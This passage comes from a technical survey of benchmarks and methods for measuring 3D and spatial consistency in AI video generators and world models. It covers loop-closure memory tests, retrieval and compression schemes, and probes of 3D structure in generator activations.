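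Wu and colleagues also tested Self-Forcing, a training method for generating video in chunks, on a small version of Wan. They trained it on 81-frame clips, then had it generate 129 frames. The motion error was modest at 0.32, but the scale error reached 2.86. The clips were good when the camera kept the object in view (a PDI score of 0.20) and worst when something briefly hid it (2.76). Showing an object again after it was hidden is a smaller version of the problem of returning to a place already seen.

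### Bending surfaces and changed objects

PDI-Bench follows one moving object and largely ignores the buildings behind it. Static scenes are a more direct test of a spatial model of a place. *GeCo* (Gu, Hur and colleagues, 2025) scores every pixel of a static scene filmed by a moving camera and maps where the geometry is inconsistent.

Their motion score starts from optical flow, the measured movement of each pixel from one frame to another. They subtract the movement that the camera alone should cause, given the estimated depth and pose, and divide the remainder by the focal length. In the faulty clip, tower B moves 500 pixels between the first and last frames instead of 167, so with a correct depth its motion score would be 0.33. Optical flow cannot follow a hidden surface, so a structure score covers those areas. To compute it, they reproject the depth map of one frame into another and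 express the difference as a share of the depth. The fused score is the square root of the sum of the two squared scores.

Gu and colleagues tested the scores on real footage to which they had added faults. In one test, they bent the foreground of one frame in a 20-frame clip and checked whether each measure could identify that frame. The motion score identified it in 72% of clips of single objects and 89% of clips of rooms, and the fused score did so in 56% and 92%. MEt3R, an earlier measure that aligns frames in 3D and then compares their features, identified it in 7% and 15%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. This fits the earlier finding that feature similarity is a weak indicator of a street's layout.

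In another test, a new object appeared behind something that had briefly blocked the view. The motion score missed almost all of these cases (4% average precision). The structure score reached 62% and the fused score 83%, so the motion and structure scores catch different faults.

The comparison of generators covers eight models, which made four clips for each of 80 prompts, such as a walk down a library aisle or an orbit around a marble bust. The table shows the results for indoor scenes. The last column is the published total movement divided by clip length.

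| Generator | Fused error | Movement per second (share of the image diagonal) |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 0.038 | 5% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.115 | 16% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 0.116 | 3% |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.143 | 23% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.153 | 19% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.196 | 17% |
| Sora 2 | 0.226 | 18% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.244 | 21% |

LTX-Video had by far the lowest error, but its videos hardly moved. Gu and colleagues warn against rewarding such clips, and conclude that commercial models are more robust because they combine movement with consistency. The indoor figures do not support this well, because videos from CogVideoX-2B, a small open model, moved almost as fast as Veo 3.1's and had a much lower error. This may be because optical flow counts all movement in the picture, including movement from a camera turning on the spot, which doesn't require the model to get depth right. Veo 3.1 did beat Sora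 2 in all four types of scene.

Gu and colleagues also describe a globe that generators keep spinning, even when the prompt asks for a static globe and a moving camera. GeCo marks the globe as an error, although a spinning globe is a possible 3D object and the generator's fault was ignoring the prompt. GeCo scores therefore depend on how well a generator follows the prompt as well as on its geometry.

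The maps can also steer a generator. When Gu and colleagues used the fused score to adjust CogVideoX-5B's latent frames during denoising, the average error on 45 prompts fell from 0.147 to 0.135. The improvement is modest but required no extra training.

### One rigid scene for a whole clip

GeCo compares frames within a short window, so it can miss a building that changes shape slowly. *GeoT2V-Bench* (Fan and Favaro, 2026) tests the whole clip at once. The June 2026 benchmark appears to be the newest ranking of many general video generators by 3D consistency, though it covers only open-weight models. It uses the same 80 prompts on 12 models and model versions, for 3,840 clips in total.

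VGGT estimates the camera path, and the software fits a cloud of small coloured 3D blobs to the clip. The blobs can move and change shape over time, so this flexible scene can reproduce the clip even if the buildings bend. The software then freezes each blob at its median position, size and rotation, and renders this rigid scene along the same camera path. If the flexible scene matches the clip but the rigid one does not, the generator has redrawn or deformed the place during the clip.

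Fan and Favaro also check whether the rigid scene produces the right movement:

agreement = 1 − ‖F_clip − F_rigid‖ / ‖F_clip‖

F_clip is the optical flow in the clip and F_rigid is the flow in the rendering. The value is 1 if the rigid scene reproduces the movement exactly, and near or below 0 if it explains none of it. The best median was 0.21, for Wan 2.2 and one version of LTX-2.3. The test is harsh, partly because it shrinks the clips to 256 × 256 pixels and samples only three pairs of neighbouring frames, which have little movement between them.

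Fan and Favaro judge a clip's geometry only if the camera moves enough to reveal it. The share of clips that failed this check ranged from 11.6% for HunyuanVideo-1.5 to 45% for MAGI-1. Among the clips that passed, MAGI-1 still had the lowest rendering error (0.054) and HunyuanVideo-1.5 had the highest (0.327), but MAGI-1's movement agreement was −1, the worst possible value. Ranking the models by rendering error alone would have put MAGI-1 first, even though it failed the movement check most often.

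The two benchmarks often give conflicting ratings to individual clips. Fan and Favaro found that 115 of the 240 clips in GeCo's most consistent quarter were in the worst quarter on at least one of their own measures. Most of these failures concerned movement. No clip that GeCo rated as highly inconsistent was in the best quarter on all their measures. A bad GeCo score therefore seems to be a reliable sign of inconsistency, but a good one doesn't establish that a single scene fits the whole clip.

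### A detector trained on real and generated clips

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are AI-generated Videos from Simulating the 3D Visual World*, avoid reconstruction because programs that estimate camera poses often fail on generated video. Instead, they trained a small network, L3DE, to distinguish 80,000 real clips from 80,000 generated by Stable Video Diffusion, an older model. Each generated clip started from the first frame of a real one, so the network could not rely on the subject or colours. Its only inputs are DINOv2 features, optical flow and estimated depth, and it scores a clip by its confidence that the clip is real.

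To check the L3DE score, Chang and colleagues had the Kling generator imitate 15 well-known test scenes, then built 3D models from both the imitations and the real footage. The score correlated at 0.76 with the quality of the 3D models and at 0.65 with people's ratings. With depth as the only input, the correlations fell to 0.31 and 0.35, while with DINOv2 features alone they were 0.72 and 0.56. L3DE therefore gets most of its predictive power from appearance and motion, and rather little from depth, its most geometric cue.

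The *L3DE project page* lists scores for eight generators, of which this table shows five. Higher is better.

| Source of the clips | All cues | Depth only |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Kling 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sora | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Luma Dream Machine 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

CogVideoX-5B is far behind Sora overall but level with it on depth. Kling 2.1 leads Sora by only 0.0009 on all cues, and three of the researchers work on the Kling team, so its first place is weak evidence that it is better than Sora.

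Like Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers for still pictures, L3DE may give a low score because of unusual patterns, in this case of camera movement, rather than broken geometry. It was trained on a single older generator, Stable Video Diffusion, which makes this problem worse. When used to detect fake videos, L3DE classified 83% of clips correctly in the test on Luma's generator but only 56% in the test on Sora, where guessing would give 50%. Sora's clips may have better geometry, or they may lack the artifacts that Stable Video Diffusion leaves.

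### How far to trust the measures

Developers built and trained the estimation programs on real footage, and the programs can fail on generated clips in two ways. They may not produce a usable reconstruction at all. Chang and colleagues had to generate clips repeatedly to get at least one usable reconstruction per scene, so their check against 3D models covers only clips consistent enough to reconstruct. A program may also produce a coherent scene from frames that contradict each other, much as MiDaS returns a depth map for a physically impossible wall. The program looks for the depths and camera path that fit best, which spreads a local fault over the whole scene and makes it look smaller. *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* describes a method that does this deliberately, shifting objects slightly in a video generator's drifting frames until they form one coherent scene. A good-looking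 3D model is therefore weak evidence that the original frames agreed.

PDI-Bench guards against such failures by reprojecting MegaSaM's 3D points into other frames and checking that the picture matches, while a vision-language model checks the outlines and tracks. If the 3D step fails, the software uses distances measured in the 2D image instead. The clip stays in the ranking, but this means that clips that may have the worst geometry get the weakest test. Fan and Favaro repeated parts of their analysis with other reconstruction programs. *GAE* also checks its results with a second estimator, but its reprojection error uses only the highest-confidence half of the pixels, and a generator's mistakes may well be in the other half.

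Real footage also scores above zero on PDI-Bench, at 0.12, because handheld cameras shake, outlines flicker and depth estimates wobble. Seedance 2.0's score of 0.24 is about twice that, and a generator that reached 0.12 would be as consistent as this test can detect. The baseline comes from only 15 clips, which show different objects from the generated ones. *GAE* uses a stricter comparison for generators that continue real scenes. It runs the same estimator on each generated video and on the real video of the same place, then compares the two camera paths. GeCo's comparison of generators does not include real footage, so it is hard to say how much of Veo 3.1's score of 0.196 comes from the measuring tools.

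The third problem is that a clip can score well because its camera barely moves. If nothing changes, h × Z stays constant, reprojection moves no pixels, and all the frames agree. *GeoVideo* (2025) notes that generated clips often change viewpoint too little to reconstruct a meaningful scene. Across all 3,840 of Fan and Favaro's clips, including those that hardly moved, the median rendering error was 0.086 for prompts that asked for slow camera movement and 0.205 for prompts that asked for fast movement. Fan and Favaro count clips with too little movement separately, while Gu and colleagues report the amount of movement beside the error and leave readers to judge it. PDI-Bench relies on prompts that ask for movement, but its score doesn't account for how much movement the clip contains, so a generator that ignored the prompt and kept the bus still would get a very low scale error.

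Fan and Favaro also tested their measures on 1,000 clips of real static scenes and 500 altered versions. Frozen clips showed almost no movement, repainted textures raised the rendering error, and bent foregrounds widened the gap between the flexible and the rigid scene. Digital zoom, which enlarges a flat picture, was a borderline case. It can look like a camera moving forward, but it gives no information about which objects are nearer.

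Other researchers create the ground truth instead of estimating it. *RigidBench* simulates objects in photorealistic rooms with the 3D program Blender, so the exact depth and path of each object are known. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a benchmark for video models used in robotics, separately tests whether a video fits one coherent 3D scene and whether that scene matches the true geometry.

Apart from these two, the benchmarks test only whether a scene is coherent, so a video of Chicago could get a perfect score while showing streets that have never existed. The miniature copy of tower B would also pass all of those tests. Most estimators recover a scene only up to an overall scale, so a whole city at half size, filmed by a camera that moves half as far, would get the same score as the original.

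## Leaving a place and coming back

A camera that moves around a block eventually returns to the street where it started. Short clips seldom show whether that street has stayed the same. In tests that check this, many video world models generate a street that fits the city but has different buildings from those shown half a minute earlier.

### How a generator loses a street

A video world model usually keeps only a short window of frames as context, because attention compares each new patch with every stored one and the computation grows with the length of the video. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) measured this on a single Nvidia H100 chip. One denoising step took 0.43 seconds with 5 seconds of video and 3.67 seconds with 90. At 95 seconds of video, the chip ran out of its 80 gigabytes of memory. According to *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), the report on a world model from Alibaba, the model may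 render a different plausible scene when the camera returns to a street that has left the window.

Longer trips make the return view match the original less closely. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test that sends a model away from a starting point and back, then compares the return frame with the frame from the first visit by feature similarity. For Matrix-Game 2, a small world model with a window of six latent frames, similarity on a straight trip out and back fell from 0.81 when the trip took 8 chunks to 0.58 at 16, 0.42 at 32 and 0.25 at 128.

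Storing more frames does not solve the problem by itself. The network marks each frame's time by rotating pairs of numbers, and attention depends on the angle between two frames, which grows with the time between them. Matrix-Game 2's training included only gaps of up to five latent frames. A frame from a minute ago produces angles that never occurred in training, so attention may fail to find it even if it is still in memory.

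Errors also build up along the path because each chunk continues from earlier chunks, including their mistakes. If every chunk drew the buildings 1% narrower than the last, they would be 28% narrower after 32 chunks (0.99³² = 0.72), although no two neighbouring chunks would look different. Training can add to the problem, because a network often learns from real earlier frames but in use has to work from its own flawed ones. DreamX-World therefore damages some of the earlier frames during training, so that the network learns to rely on them less when they contain errors.

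Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SceneMemBench*, separate forgetting from the build-up of errors. They recorded camera paths through 33 scenes in the game engine Unreal. In one version of the test, six models receive the true video until shortly before the return and generate only the last few seconds. In the other, they generate the whole trip from a single image. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best average geometry scores for new viewpoints when it received the true video, but came fifth when it generated the whole trip. Errors made along the way probably caused the drop, though the two versions use different scoring methods, so only the rankings are comparable.

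Some of these errors concern the camera. In one example, HY-WorldPlay redrew a group of ruins correctly, but its final view best matched a point 24 degrees short of where the camera should have stopped. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 24-degree error would shift tower A by 445 pixels. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, it would look as if the model had failed to preserve the scene.

### Shapes of the return path

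The simplest test path goes out and back. *World-T3* (2026) reverses the camera at frame 80 and compares each outbound frame t with frame 160 − t, which should show the same view. *WorldMemBench* (2026) includes paths on which the camera turns away and back up to three times. On such short trips, the frames the generator needs may still be in its context window.

In a closed-loop test, the camera returns to its starting view without reversing its path. *WorldMemBench* moves it forward, right, backward and left around a square while it keeps facing the same way. Other tests turn it through a full circle. New scenery keeps appearing until the end, when the last view must match the first.

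The third kind of path returns to the scene from another direction. If the camera sees the two towers from the starting point and later returns to a spot 50 m west of that point, a copy of the first frame would show them in the wrong order. The generator has to do something equivalent to reprojection. This kind of path is the best test of a spatial model, because a generator could pass the other two by reproducing a stored picture.

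LoopNav, a benchmark in the game Minecraft, combines the last two. The model receives true frames from a walk from A to B to C and must generate the walk from C straight back to A, past places it may have seen only from other positions. Unlike LoopBench, LoopNav has the true view at every step, because the game supplies it.

### R2M-Bench and the problem of clips that barely move

A generator can score well on return tests by hardly moving, as it can on tests of a single clip. *R2M-Bench* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with control frames from the same video. It starts from 100 pictures, 44 of them urban, and sends the camera along three paths from each: out and back, a path that combines travel and turns, and a closed loop. The videos have about 481 frames.

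For each pair of frames at which the camera should be back in the same position, the software picks a control pair from the same video, about equally far apart in time but not a return. It also picks pairs only a few frames apart, which show how similar the video's frames are when little memory is needed. The score is

NMR = (s_return − s_control) / (s_near − s_control)

where s is the average similarity of each kind of pair, and NMR stands for normalized memory ratio. Suppose the return pairs score 0.80, the control pairs 0.70 and the near pairs 0.95. The result is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4, so the return is 40% of the way from the control level to the near level. In a frozen video, the return and control pairs score the same, which gives 0.

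The ratio becomes unreliable when a video is almost frozen. Scores of 0.981, 0.979 and 0.982 would give 0.67, even though the camera has barely moved. Gu, Gao and colleagues therefore advise reading the ratio alongside the raw difference between return and control pairs, and they average the differences over many videos before dividing.

They apply this to five dimensions:

- appearance fidelity, which compares colours, textures and fine detail
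- scene identity, which uses DINOv2 and two place-recognition models to compare the frames as places
- object identity, which checks whether objects from the first frame reappear in the second
- local geometry, which matches points between the frames and checks whether the matches fit two views of one rigid scene
- persistent state, for which a vision-language model rates whether both frames show the same scene in a compatible condition

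The table shows the overall ratio, which weights the five dimensions equally, and the ratios for two of them. Each of these two is the average of the published ratios for that dimension's measures.

| System | What it keeps from earlier frames | Appearance | Local geometry | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamX-World-Memo | Retrieves frames with overlapping views | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| HY-WorldPlay | Retrieves frames with overlapping views | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
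| Matrix-Game 3 | Retrieves frames with overlapping views | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Lyra-2 | Retrieves frames by 3D geometry | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| LingBot-World-2-Fast | Earlier frames in the context | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | Earlier frames in the context | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| SANA-WM | A compact running state | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| WonderWorld (for reference) | An explicit 3D scene | 2.73 | 1.15 | 1.51 |

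Unlike a video model, WonderWorld builds a 3D scene and renders it. A ratio can exceed 1 because returning to the same position gives nearly the same picture, while the frames just before the return differ slightly as the camera moves.

DreamX-World-Memo leads mainly because of appearance. Its return frames resemble the first visit about as much as neighbouring frames resemble each other, but its geometry gets less than halfway to that standard. Its scores also fell sharply on the closed loop, where HY-WorldPlay held up better. The team that built the benchmark also built DreamX-World-Memo, so its first place calls for some caution. The results for the other models have outside support. In the whole-trip version of SceneMemBench, which a different group built, HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3 also scored well above LingBot-World and SANA-WM.

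The correction for motion seems to work. When Gu, Gao and colleagues sorted DreamX-World-Memo's videos by speed, the DINOv2 similarity of return pairs fell from 0.92 in the slow group to 0.69 in the fast group, but their advantage over the control pairs stayed between 0.06 and 0.07.

Agreement with human ratings is less convincing. Six people rated the consistency of 210 videos, and the overall ratio had a rank correlation of 0.55 with their ratings. Plain similarity reached 0.59, although it was biased towards slow videos. Adjusting for motion, camera control and path type reduced the correlations to 0.11 for the ratio and 0.22 for similarity. The benchmark can separate models that differ greatly, but it is not reliable for judging which of two similar videos is more consistent.

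### Revisit-Bench and true frames of real scenes

*Learning to Retrieve* introduces Revisit-Bench, which uses 300 real scenes, half from RealEstate10K and half from DL3DV, two collections of real footage. The benchmark takes the camera path of a real video and reverses it exactly. In one version, the camera follows the path for 40 frames and is back at the start at frame 80. In the other, it turns back after 24 frames, reaches the start at frame 48 and follows the original path again for 32 more frames. The real camera passed through every position on the way back, so a real frame exists for each.

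The main score compares only one of these frames, the one at the moment of return, with the picture the generator received at the beginning. A video in which the camera never moved would match that picture perfectly. Revisit-Bench measures the camera path separately, which would reveal a frozen video, but the return score itself has no correction like the one in R2M-Bench.

The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

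PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. SANA-WM scored 15.5 dB, a typical error of about 43 per pixel. With the paper's learned retrieval, the same model reached 17.3 dB, or about 35. VMem, which retrieves stored frames using a 3D index, scored 16.9. Even the best result is far from the original picture, but a slight error in the camera's position is enough to produce a large pixel error.

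The test clips are 81 frames long, the same length as the clips the researchers used to train their own models. That is probably too short to test whether those models can still reproduce a street after it has left a long context. The test clips do test whether the models can handle a reversal, because the training clips contained no loops.

### Coming back from another direction

In the version of SceneMemBench that supplies the true video, the last frame shows either a view the model has already seen or a new view of the same scene. Averaged over the six models, feature similarity to the true frame was 0.78 for seen views and 0.60 for new ones. Depths estimated with Depth Anything 3, a cruder check on layout, differed between the generated and true frames by an average of 36% for seen views and 58% for new ones.

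The trips to new viewpoints also had longer histories, which could explain part of the gap. Si and colleagues therefore added 80 cases in which the camera also travelled but ended on a view it had already seen. The models still did better on these cases than on new views, on all six measures.

In the version where the models generate the whole trip, a vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the first frame with the return frame. The table gives its geometry scores, from 0 to 1, with 15 cases per cell.

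| Model | Turn away and back | Full circle | Walk forward, then look back | Return from a new spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Happy Oyster | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

HY-WorldPlay was nearly perfect when the camera turned back the way it came, but scored only 0.39 when the camera kept turning in a full circle to reach the same view. The final view should be the same in both cases, so the first score is weak evidence that the model holds a stable layout of its surroundings. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 was the only model that did well on both tests and on returns from a new spot.

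The low scores in the third column may be partly due to the test's design. The first frame looks down a street and the last one looks back up it, so the two pictures share few surfaces. Two people who compared the same videos agreed with Gemini's preferences on geometry in only 62% of these cases, versus 87% for the full circle.

### Fitting more of the past into the context

One remedy is to compress old frames. Oshima, Iwasawa and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPack*, fit 22 earlier frames into the space of four. Two frames keep their full detail, four shrink to a quarter of their size, and sixteen shrink to a sixteenth, which takes up 2 + 1 + 1 frames' worth of space. The program decides which frames to shrink by how much each one's field of view overlaps with the current one. It scores a frame as

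s = o − 0.2 Δt

where o is the overlap, from 0 to 1, and Δt is the frame's age as a share of the trip so far. An old frame of the right building therefore usually beats a recent frame of something else.

Combining retrieval by overlap with compression raised PSNR on LoopNav's shortest out-and-back trips to 13.3 dB, from 12.2 for a model that uses the last four frames. Packing the 22 most recent frames without regard to overlap gave 13.0, and retrieving the four best-overlapping frames without compression gave 12.8. The gains from the two parts are small next to the variation between trips of 1 to 2 dB. At the longest range, PSNR rose more, from 8.7 to 11.9 dB. The denoising network took 16% longer per step.

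Wu, Elflein and colleagues propose WorldTrace to help attention retrieve stored frames that it otherwise misses. The method gives each stored frame a new time label within the range the network saw in training, and it needs no retraining. On LoopBench, WorldTrace raised average feature similarity on return from 0.59 to 0.78 with the same six-frame window, although it holds more in memory outside the window. At 128 chunks, similarity was 0.70 with WorldTrace and 0.25 without it.

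WorldTrace's results depended heavily on what its memory contained. When it kept only averages of old frames, similarity was 0.58, no better than with no memory of old frames, probably because averages lose the details that distinguish one place from another. When it kept selected frames whole, similarity rose to 0.72. The full method combines both. The method barely helped when the camera turned through a full circle (0.42 instead of 0.41). LoopBench has no control for clips that barely move, but all these comparisons use the same underlying model and the same paths.

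### Finding old frames by camera position

Retrieval systems such as HY-WorldPlay and DreamX-World store earlier frames with their camera poses. Before each new chunk, a program finds the stored frames whose field of view overlaps most with the upcoming one and adds them to the context. The four systems that retrieve frames ranked in the top four among the video models in R2M-Bench. Gu, Gao and colleagues caution that the models also differ in size and training, so the ranking does not prove that retrieval caused the better results. *WorldPack* isolates the effect of retrieval by comparing results within a single model, but the gain was only 0.6 dB on the shortest trips.

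In a city, two cameras can have overlapping fields of view but see none of the same things because a building stands between them. Oshima and colleagues note that scores based on this overlap may work less well where objects block the view.

### Keeping a 3D record

A system can also store the scene itself instead of pictures, for example as a cloud of 3D points estimated from the frames so far. To draw a new view, it projects the points into the camera and has the generator fill in whatever they don't cover. When the camera returns to a place, the new view matches the earlier one because the points have not moved. WonderWorld, which uses a 3D scene, scored 1.51 in R2M-Bench, more than twice as high as the best video model, so a 3D scene may help a lot.

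*Learning to Retrieve* points out, though, that errors in the 3D estimate carry over into the video. If the software placed tower B 100 m away instead of 300 m, every later view would repeat the mistake. Maintaining the record can also slow generation. VMem, which uses 3D surface patches to look up stored frames, rebuilt its index at every step, and its time per denoising step rose from 0.70 to 3.38 seconds as the video grew from 5 to 95 seconds.

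### Learned retrieval

The method in *Learning to Retrieve*, called L2R, replaces the external store with a running state inside the network. In three of every four blocks, a table of numbers S takes the place of ordinary attention. The table has a fixed size, and the network updates it with each patch t:

S_t = γ_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

The second term stores the new patch in the table as content v_t under key k_t. The factor γ_t depends on the camera pose and controls how much of each part of the old table the network uses. A learned switch turns this selection on when the camera points at something already in its earlier views, and otherwise leaves the old table unchanged.

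To train the switch, the researchers estimated depth in the training videos and used reprojection to label every patch showing a surface that had left the view and come back. The network needs these labels only during training. Generation requires no 3D estimate, and the time per step stayed at about 0.5 seconds however long the video was.

The paper also tests L2R on Echo-Memory, an earlier set of memory tests, with Alibaba's Wan2.1 as the base model. When the camera returned to an earlier pose, PSNR between the outgoing and returning frames was 10.3 dB without memory and 13.1 with L2R. Most of that gain came from the running state, which reached 12.7 without learned selection. VMem scored about the same as L2R, at 13.2. On unfamiliar scenes, L2R scored 73 and VMem 65 when a vision-language model judged whether the scene and its objects were still there after the return. A table of fixed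 size also fills up. When the researchers replaced seven of every eight attention layers instead of three of four, performance fell to about the level of a model without memory.

### What Google DeepMind said about Genie 3

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, Google DeepMind's world model, on 5 August 2025. It generates 720p video at 24 frames per second while a user moves around. They wrote that its environments stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute, or about 1,440 frames. In their example, trees beside a Greek temple look the same after going out of view and coming back during a 40-second clip.

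Genie 3 generates its worlds frame by frame from the description and the user's actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast this with methods that depend on an explicit 3D representation, such as NeRFs. They call Genie 3's consistency an emergent capability, meaning that the developers did not build it in separately, and argue that worlds made this way are richer and more dynamic. They also acknowledge that generating a world step by step is harder than generating a whole video, because errors tend to accumulate.

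The announcement gave no measurements of memory and did not explain how the model looks up what it showed a minute earlier. SceneMemBench's results from 2026 broadly support the claim, since Genie 3 had the highest average scores of eight models on trips of up to a minute. But it sometimes failed, and Si and colleagues show two cases in which the return frame depicts a different scene from the one the user left.

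### Does a stored memory count as the generator's own spatial model?

The definition of a spatial model allows the information to be stored in the network or in a separate program. A robot that practices in a simulated street needs the street to be there when it returns, wherever the information is stored, so for this purpose the whole system should be judged. But a consistent return may not show what a network learns about space by training on video, because the separate program may have produced the consistency.

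When a generator uses an explicit 3D record of a place, most of the spatial model is outside the network. The record stores the layout as points, and a projection formula is used to calculate how that layout looks from a new position. The generator adds surfaces and fills gaps, so if the place looks the same when the camera returns, that is little evidence that the generator could keep tower B behind tower A without the record.

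When a system stores frames, the program tracks where the camera has been, usually from the commanded moves, and picks the relevant pictures. The network can copy a picture if the camera returns to an old position, but it has to work out how the scene looks from a new position. The gap between seen and new views in SceneMemBench therefore roughly indicates what the network itself contributes, and the models were clearly worse on new views.

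In a single test scene, Si and colleagues also hid one region in the early stored frames and left the most recent frames unchanged. When the camera returned, similarity to the true picture in that region fell from 0.79 to −0.03 for Matrix-Game 3.5, and from 0.70 to 0.58 for HY-WorldPlay. Hiding an equally large area elsewhere made almost no difference. So the models do use the stored frames, and Matrix-Game 3.5, at least, had no other source for what stood in that spot.

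*Learning to Retrieve* argues that an external memory is poorly matched to the way the network generates, and that the network should learn when to look back and at what. L2R has a better claim to a spatial model of its own, since the network stores the record and chooses what to use from it. But the researchers used 3D geometry to teach it when to look back, and its loop results are no better than VMem's. Genie 3 may have the strongest claim, but Google DeepMind has not described its memory in enough detail to tell. Gu, Gao and colleagues avoid the issue by defining memory as behaviour and making no claim about the mechanism behind it.

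All of these memories start out nearly empty and fill up with what the generator has drawn. If a clip begins with a photograph of tower A alone, the generator may draw a car park where tower B really stands, and a good memory would then bring back the same car park on every visit.

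## Three-dimensional structure inside video generators

A generator needs depths and camera poses, or something equivalent, to draw a remembered place from a new position. Several teams have looked for this information in the activations of video generators, and a few have changed the activations to see whether the video changes too.

### Reading 3D positions from a real clip

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, tested four video generators and three other networks. For each generator, they compressed a real clip with the generator's autoencoder, mixed in noise, ran a single denoising step with an empty prompt, and recorded the activations of one layer. They call these activations frozen features because the generator's weights stay fixed while a probe learns from them.

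The probe receives the activations for the first frame of the clip and three later ones, at least five frames apart. It is a small transformer with four layers. In each layer, patches exchange information through attention, first within their own frame and then across all four frames. The probe predicts a depth map for each frame, the camera pose of each frame relative to the first, and a point map, which gives the 3D position of the surface seen at each pixel, measured from the first camera.

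The point map is the hardest target, as tower B shows. The tower is 300 m ahead of the camera both before and after the 50 m walk west, so its correct depth doesn't change. Its distance to the camera's right grows from 50 m to 100 m, but the point map has to put it at 50 m in both frames, so the probe must account for the camera's movement. This makes predicting the point map close to a test for a persistent scene.

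Huang and colleagues trained and tested the probes on clips in which the camera circles a single object (CO3Dv2) and on clips of large, cluttered scenes (DL3DV). They ran VGGT on all the frames of each clip to get the reference depths, points and poses. Before scoring, they rescaled each scene to a standard size and aligned the predicted points with the reference points. The point error is the average distance between the two sets of points. It has no unit, and the table gives it multiplied by ten, as in the paper. The pose score is the share of frame pairs whose camera movement the probe predicts correctly, averaged over error tolerances from 0 to 30 degrees, so higher is better.

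| Source of the activations | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes | Pose score, scenes | Point error, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (single images) | 2.81 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| V-JEPA (learned from video, does not generate) | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| CogVideoX | 1.75 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Aether (CogVideoX retrained with 3D data) | 1.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 1.31 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
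| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Fast3R (trained to predict 3D points) | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

On large scenes, Wan's activations gave a point error 24% lower than that of Fast3R, a network trained on 3D data. Fast3R was slightly more accurate on objects. Its training data included the object collection but not the scenes, so the object test favours it.

DINOv2 had a lower depth error on scenes than CogVideoX but a much higher point error. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so its activations contain nothing about how the frames relate to each other. Huang and colleagues conclude that exchanging information between frames is critical for placing a whole scene in one set of coordinates.

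They also tested whether Wan's activations are useful in practice. They trained two versions of VGGT from scratch on these two collections, a standard one and one with Wan's frozen features in place of the usual image features. The point error on scenes was 2.75 for the standard version and 1.03 for the Wan version. The Wan version typically did better even with less than a tenth of the training data.

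### Layers, retraining and size

Huang and colleagues compared three layers and four noise levels in each generator. Middle layers with a small, but not the smallest, amount of noise always worked best. They call these "early" denoising steps because they number the steps from the clean clip, although a generator reaches these noise levels towards the end of making a video. They suggest that early layers have not yet formed high-level features and that late ones specialise in the pixels of each frame. With almost no noise the denoiser has little to remove, while heavy noise hides the scene.

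Retraining on 3D data helped only on material similar to the training data. Aether, trained mostly on large synthetic scenes from games and simulators, did better than CogVideoX on DL3DV but slightly worse on objects, where its point error was 0.501, compared with 0.485 for CogVideoX.

Larger models were not always better. On a subset of the object clips, the point error was 23% lower for the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan than for the 1.3-billion version, but 2% higher for the 5-billion version of CogVideoX than for the 2-billion version. Wan's developers also added high-quality footage when they scaled up, so the data may explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues could test only published models, and none came in versions that differed only in the amount of training data.

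### How much the probe does by itself

Like the decoder that Akarken and colleagues trained on FLUX, this probe is large enough to infer some of the three-dimensional structure itself. The DINOv2 result indicates how well it does with features that don't combine information across frames, and its error there was more than two and a half times its error with Wan. When Huang and colleagues halved the probe's width, all the errors on scenes rose (to 1.32 for Wan, 1.55 for Fast3R and 3.34 for DINOv2), but the ranking stayed the same.

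The comparison with DINOv2 favours video models in one respect, because they process the whole clip before the probe picks four frames, while the DINOv2 probe never has access to the footage in between. If the camera has moved far, the four frames may share few surfaces, and only the frames between them show how they connect. The DINOv2 probe fails badly on one clip of a building whose first view barely overlaps with the others. Part of the gap may therefore come from the extra footage rather than anything the generator learned about space. Testing an untrained copy of Wan would have shown how large that part is, but the controls were DINOv2 and Fast3R, both trained.

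The reference points are also estimates from another model, as the MiDaS depths were in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and the score ignores the scene's overall size.

The more serious limit is that the model is given the scene as input, as image generators were when researchers probed them with real photographs. The experiment measures how well the model perceives a supplied scene, not whether it can lay out a new one from noise. It also does not test whether the model has a map of any city, since the probe would do just as well on a clip of a film set.

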